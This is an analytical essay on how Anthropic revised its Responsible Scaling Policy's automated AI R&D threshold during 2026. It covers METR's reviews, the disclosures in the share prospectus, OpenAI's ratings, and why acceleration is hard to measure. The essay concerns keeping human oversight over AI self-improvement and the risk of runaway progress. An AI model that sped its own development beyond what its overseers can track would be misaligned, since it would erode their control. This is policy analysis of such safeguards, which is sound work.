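Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change the AI R&D threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, changed it again after people asked what would happen if AI were doing a great deal of research but overall progress was no faster than before.

Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index. Then chips and data become scarce, and without AI's help the gain would fall to 5. AI doubles the pace, which brings it back to 10. Under version 3.1 this could count as a doubling, because 10 is twice 5. Under version 3.4 the pace must also be double the fastest pace that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If that pace was 10, the models would now need to gain 20 points a year.

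Anthropic said the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI's growing contribution only makes up for growing shortages, there may be good reason to expect steady progress to continue. The test in version 3.1 was whether the trend "could" lead to still greater acceleration, but version 3.4 requires this to seem likely.

The reasoning about runaway progress is sound, but it depends on the shortages continuing. If new chip factories in the example restored non-AI research to its old pace, the same AI tools might suddenly bring the gain to 20 points a year. The laboratory would have had advance warning but, under the policy, would not have counted it. Half of its progress would also already depend on AI, which matters for human oversight whether or not the total is rising.

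| Version | When the threshold is met | What progress is compared with | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | A model could fit two years of progress into one | 2018–2024 | General rewrite of the policy |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff, or progress doubles for reasons plausibly linked to automation | The pace expected without significant AI help | Readers could not tell whether doubling meant capabilities or productivity |
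| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | As in 3.1, but further acceleration must seem likely | That pace and the fastest sustained without such help | Steady or slowing progress should not count |

Version 3.4 was apparently still the current policy in mid-November 2026. Earlier that month Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

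### From "less than a factor of 2" to threshold met

Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3.4 covered its models as of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. In the public version, published in August, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the figure was closer to 2 than this suggested. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated from its figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

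METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Anthropic's published estimates in the autumn also did not establish that progress had doubled. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, which did not rule out a doubling, and the card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had published its R&D Automation Index in September, but the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) said this did not make clear how close the company thought it was to recursive self-improvement.

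Anthropic made its next announcements in the prospectus for its planned share listing. Zinner compared three versions of it. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had already identified one late in the past, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace of progress and on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current ones.

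The day before that last filing, Anthropic had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. It also did not think the model was close to replacing the whole research staff. The system card and the filing are compatible, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Few readers would look for such an important safety decision in a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

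### What happens now that Anthropic has met it

Anthropic had finished some of its planned measures before it made this determination. It had launched its ambitious security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met its goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared the system's results with those of its bug bounties on biological weapons safeguards.

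Other consequences are less clear because they depend on whether a particular model is "highly capable", the policy's term for a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated R&D threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must examine the full version. But Anthropic has declared that it met the threshold without naming any model that did, so Anthropic could read the policy as requiring outside review from now on, or only once a specific model qualifies.

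The same problem affects the policy's remaining commitments to delay development, which also depend on highly capable models. Anthropic must delay as needed if it has such a model, or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Expecting to double the pace of progress with future models might well count as "imminently". But Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence about its competitors while OpenAI, as The Indian Express notes, reports strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic must also delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as its competitors' if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Such evidence about every competitor would be hard to obtain. The November determination therefore probably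 doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down.

This confusion arises because rules about individual models are tied to a measure of a company's pace. AI R&D-4 did not have this problem because it depended on whether a given model could do the junior researcher's job, even if that was hard to determine.

### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI has kept its April 2025 definition of self-improvement, while Anthropic has rewritten its own. OpenAI placed o3 and o4-mini below the High level that month because they did poorly on realistic engineering and research tasks.

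In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first time one of its models had reached a Critical level. Self-improvement has separate levels, so a model can be Critical in one category and below High in the other. OpenAI's announcements that month suggest it did not believe it had fully automated AI R&D, because it described an automated researcher as a goal for 2028 and wrote that people still set its research priorities.

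Whether OpenAI has reached High is harder to judge. An "intern" that often needs human help is not much like a mid-career engineer, but it could still meet the definition, which requires only an equal total benefit. OpenAI's heavy use of agents by August 2026 makes this plausible. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to show how much more research its staff completed than they would have in 2024.

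Because OpenAI has kept its definition fixed, nobody can accuse it of changing the threshold as its models get close to it. Keeping the definition fixed also means that OpenAI hasn't publicly dealt with the ambiguities Anthropic has tried to fix, such as how the threshold applies if AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down.

### A better measure or a lost warning

Anthropic's changes can be read as replacing a poor proxy. If the worry is that AI progress will outrun safety work, the pace of progress is what matters, and AI replacing junior researchers was only an indirect sign of it. The events of 2026 support this reading. By October, the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled while people still directed the research, and METR estimated that AI caused most of the increase. Under the old threshold, Anthropic might still have been arguing about whether Claude could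 handle a week of ambiguous work without a manager.

The less charitable interpretation is that Anthropic removed an early trigger just as its models approached it. It dropped AI R&D-4, the lower of its two existing thresholds, two weeks after publicly struggling to rule it out. It then revised the higher threshold twice in under five months. Version 3.1 excluded the productivity reading, which staff surveys suggested was already satisfied, and version 3.4 made the doubling test harder to meet a week before the date that its next Risk Report would cover.

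Some of the revisions, however, made the threshold easier to meet. Version 3.1 added replacing the whole research staff as another way to meet it, and allowed Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Without the word "expect", Anthropic might not have declared the threshold met in November. If it had only wanted to avoid the threshold, it probably would not have added that word, or declared the threshold met while its newest model was still below it.

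Anthropic also kept its existing protections, as Williams and Freund emphasise, and the sabotage threshold came to cover the main concern behind AI R&D-4. The delay was limited too, because even if Opus 4.6 had already reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic declared the supposedly higher threshold met less than nine months after deleting the lower one.

Nine months is a long time at this speed of development, though, and the new policy reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic previously had to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, whereas it now considers the threshold met if it determines that it has been. For example, an estimated speed-up of 1.97 is not sufficiently far below 2, so the old rule would have required Anthropic to act as if it had crossed the threshold in July. The new rule allowed it to report that it was probably still below.

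In every version from 3.0 to 3.4, Anthropic says it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards. AI R&D-4 was plainly meant to be an earlier threshold, but it wasn't easy to measure. A better replacement might have been a sustained speed-up of 1.3 times, for example, or AI completing a quarter of research tasks with only light supervision. Anthropic has published figures that could support either one but has not tied safeguards to them.

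On this evidence, Anthropic was right that a junior researcher's job is a bad measure of the pace of progress. But that didn't justify dropping the affirmative case, which Anthropic could have attached to the new sabotage threshold. Nor did it justify leaving no threshold between ordinary AI assistance and a doubling of progress.

### Lag and the problem with forecasts

A pace-based threshold can detect partial automation in every role at once, and it doesn't become harder to meet as junior researchers' jobs change. An outside evaluator with enough data can also calculate the pace, as METR did. But Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that the pace is hard to measure.

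The most obvious problem is that the evidence comes late. A laboratory learns how capable a model is only after doing the research that produced it, and needs several models to tell a faster trend from one unusually good release. METR dates the faster growth to October 2025, but its assessment came out in November 2026. By then, on its own estimate, Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the old pace.

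Acting on expectations avoids this delay but makes the decision much harder to check. Anthropic didn't specify in its filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. According to Zinner, forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers would probably disagree about it even if they could see it.

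This matters more when Anthropic might withhold a warning than when it has chosen to give one. Anthropic can use a forecast to justify declaring a threshold met, but it could equally use a more optimistic forecast to justify waiting. Outsiders could not tell whether the company had chosen the forecast before or after deciding what to do.

### Which baseline, and which cause

The result also depends on which models one counts. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when one includes the unreleased models, so a member of the public could apply the policy's definition carefully and still get the wrong answer.

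Even with all the models, the data are too imprecise to show whether progress has doubled. METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and Anthropic's policy gives no rule for what to do when the interval includes 2. The result also depends on which period is used for comparison. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 had come from factors other than AI. If that faster period was 1.3 times the long-run pace and counts as progress without significant AI help, the threshold rises from 2 to 2.6 times the long-run pace.

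Separating AI's contribution from other causes is even harder. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted.

METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI added 0.72 of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace would still have risen to 1.18 without it. Progress was therefore 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. On a strict reading of version 3.4, Anthropic would need to reach a pace of 2 × 1.18 = 2.36.

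Anthropic probably didn't intend this strict reading. The policy has a separate test for whether automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, which would be pointless if the comparison already removed every other cause. If the "expected" pace is the old trend, METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to the threshold and may be over it. Two people could accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about whether the observed pace met the threshold, which may help explain why Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed it while Anthropic relied on its forecasts.

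### How much acceleration is too much

Anthropic never shows why the line should be at a doubling instead of at 1.5 or 3 times the old pace. The fivefold speed-up in the lagging indicator for OpenAI's Critical level, which a LessWrong critique attacked in May 2026, is even harder to defend. METR's broadest estimate for Anthropic ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so Anthropic could have met its own threshold while still being far below the speed-up in OpenAI's.

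The critique proposes instead a limit on the length of task that a model can complete. This would be easier for outsiders to check, but it would again measure a model's skill instead of its effect on research. A simpler improvement would be for OpenAI to keep its definition and lower the speedup it requires. Currently, a laboratory could progress at four times the 2024 pace for a year without meeting the lagging indicator.
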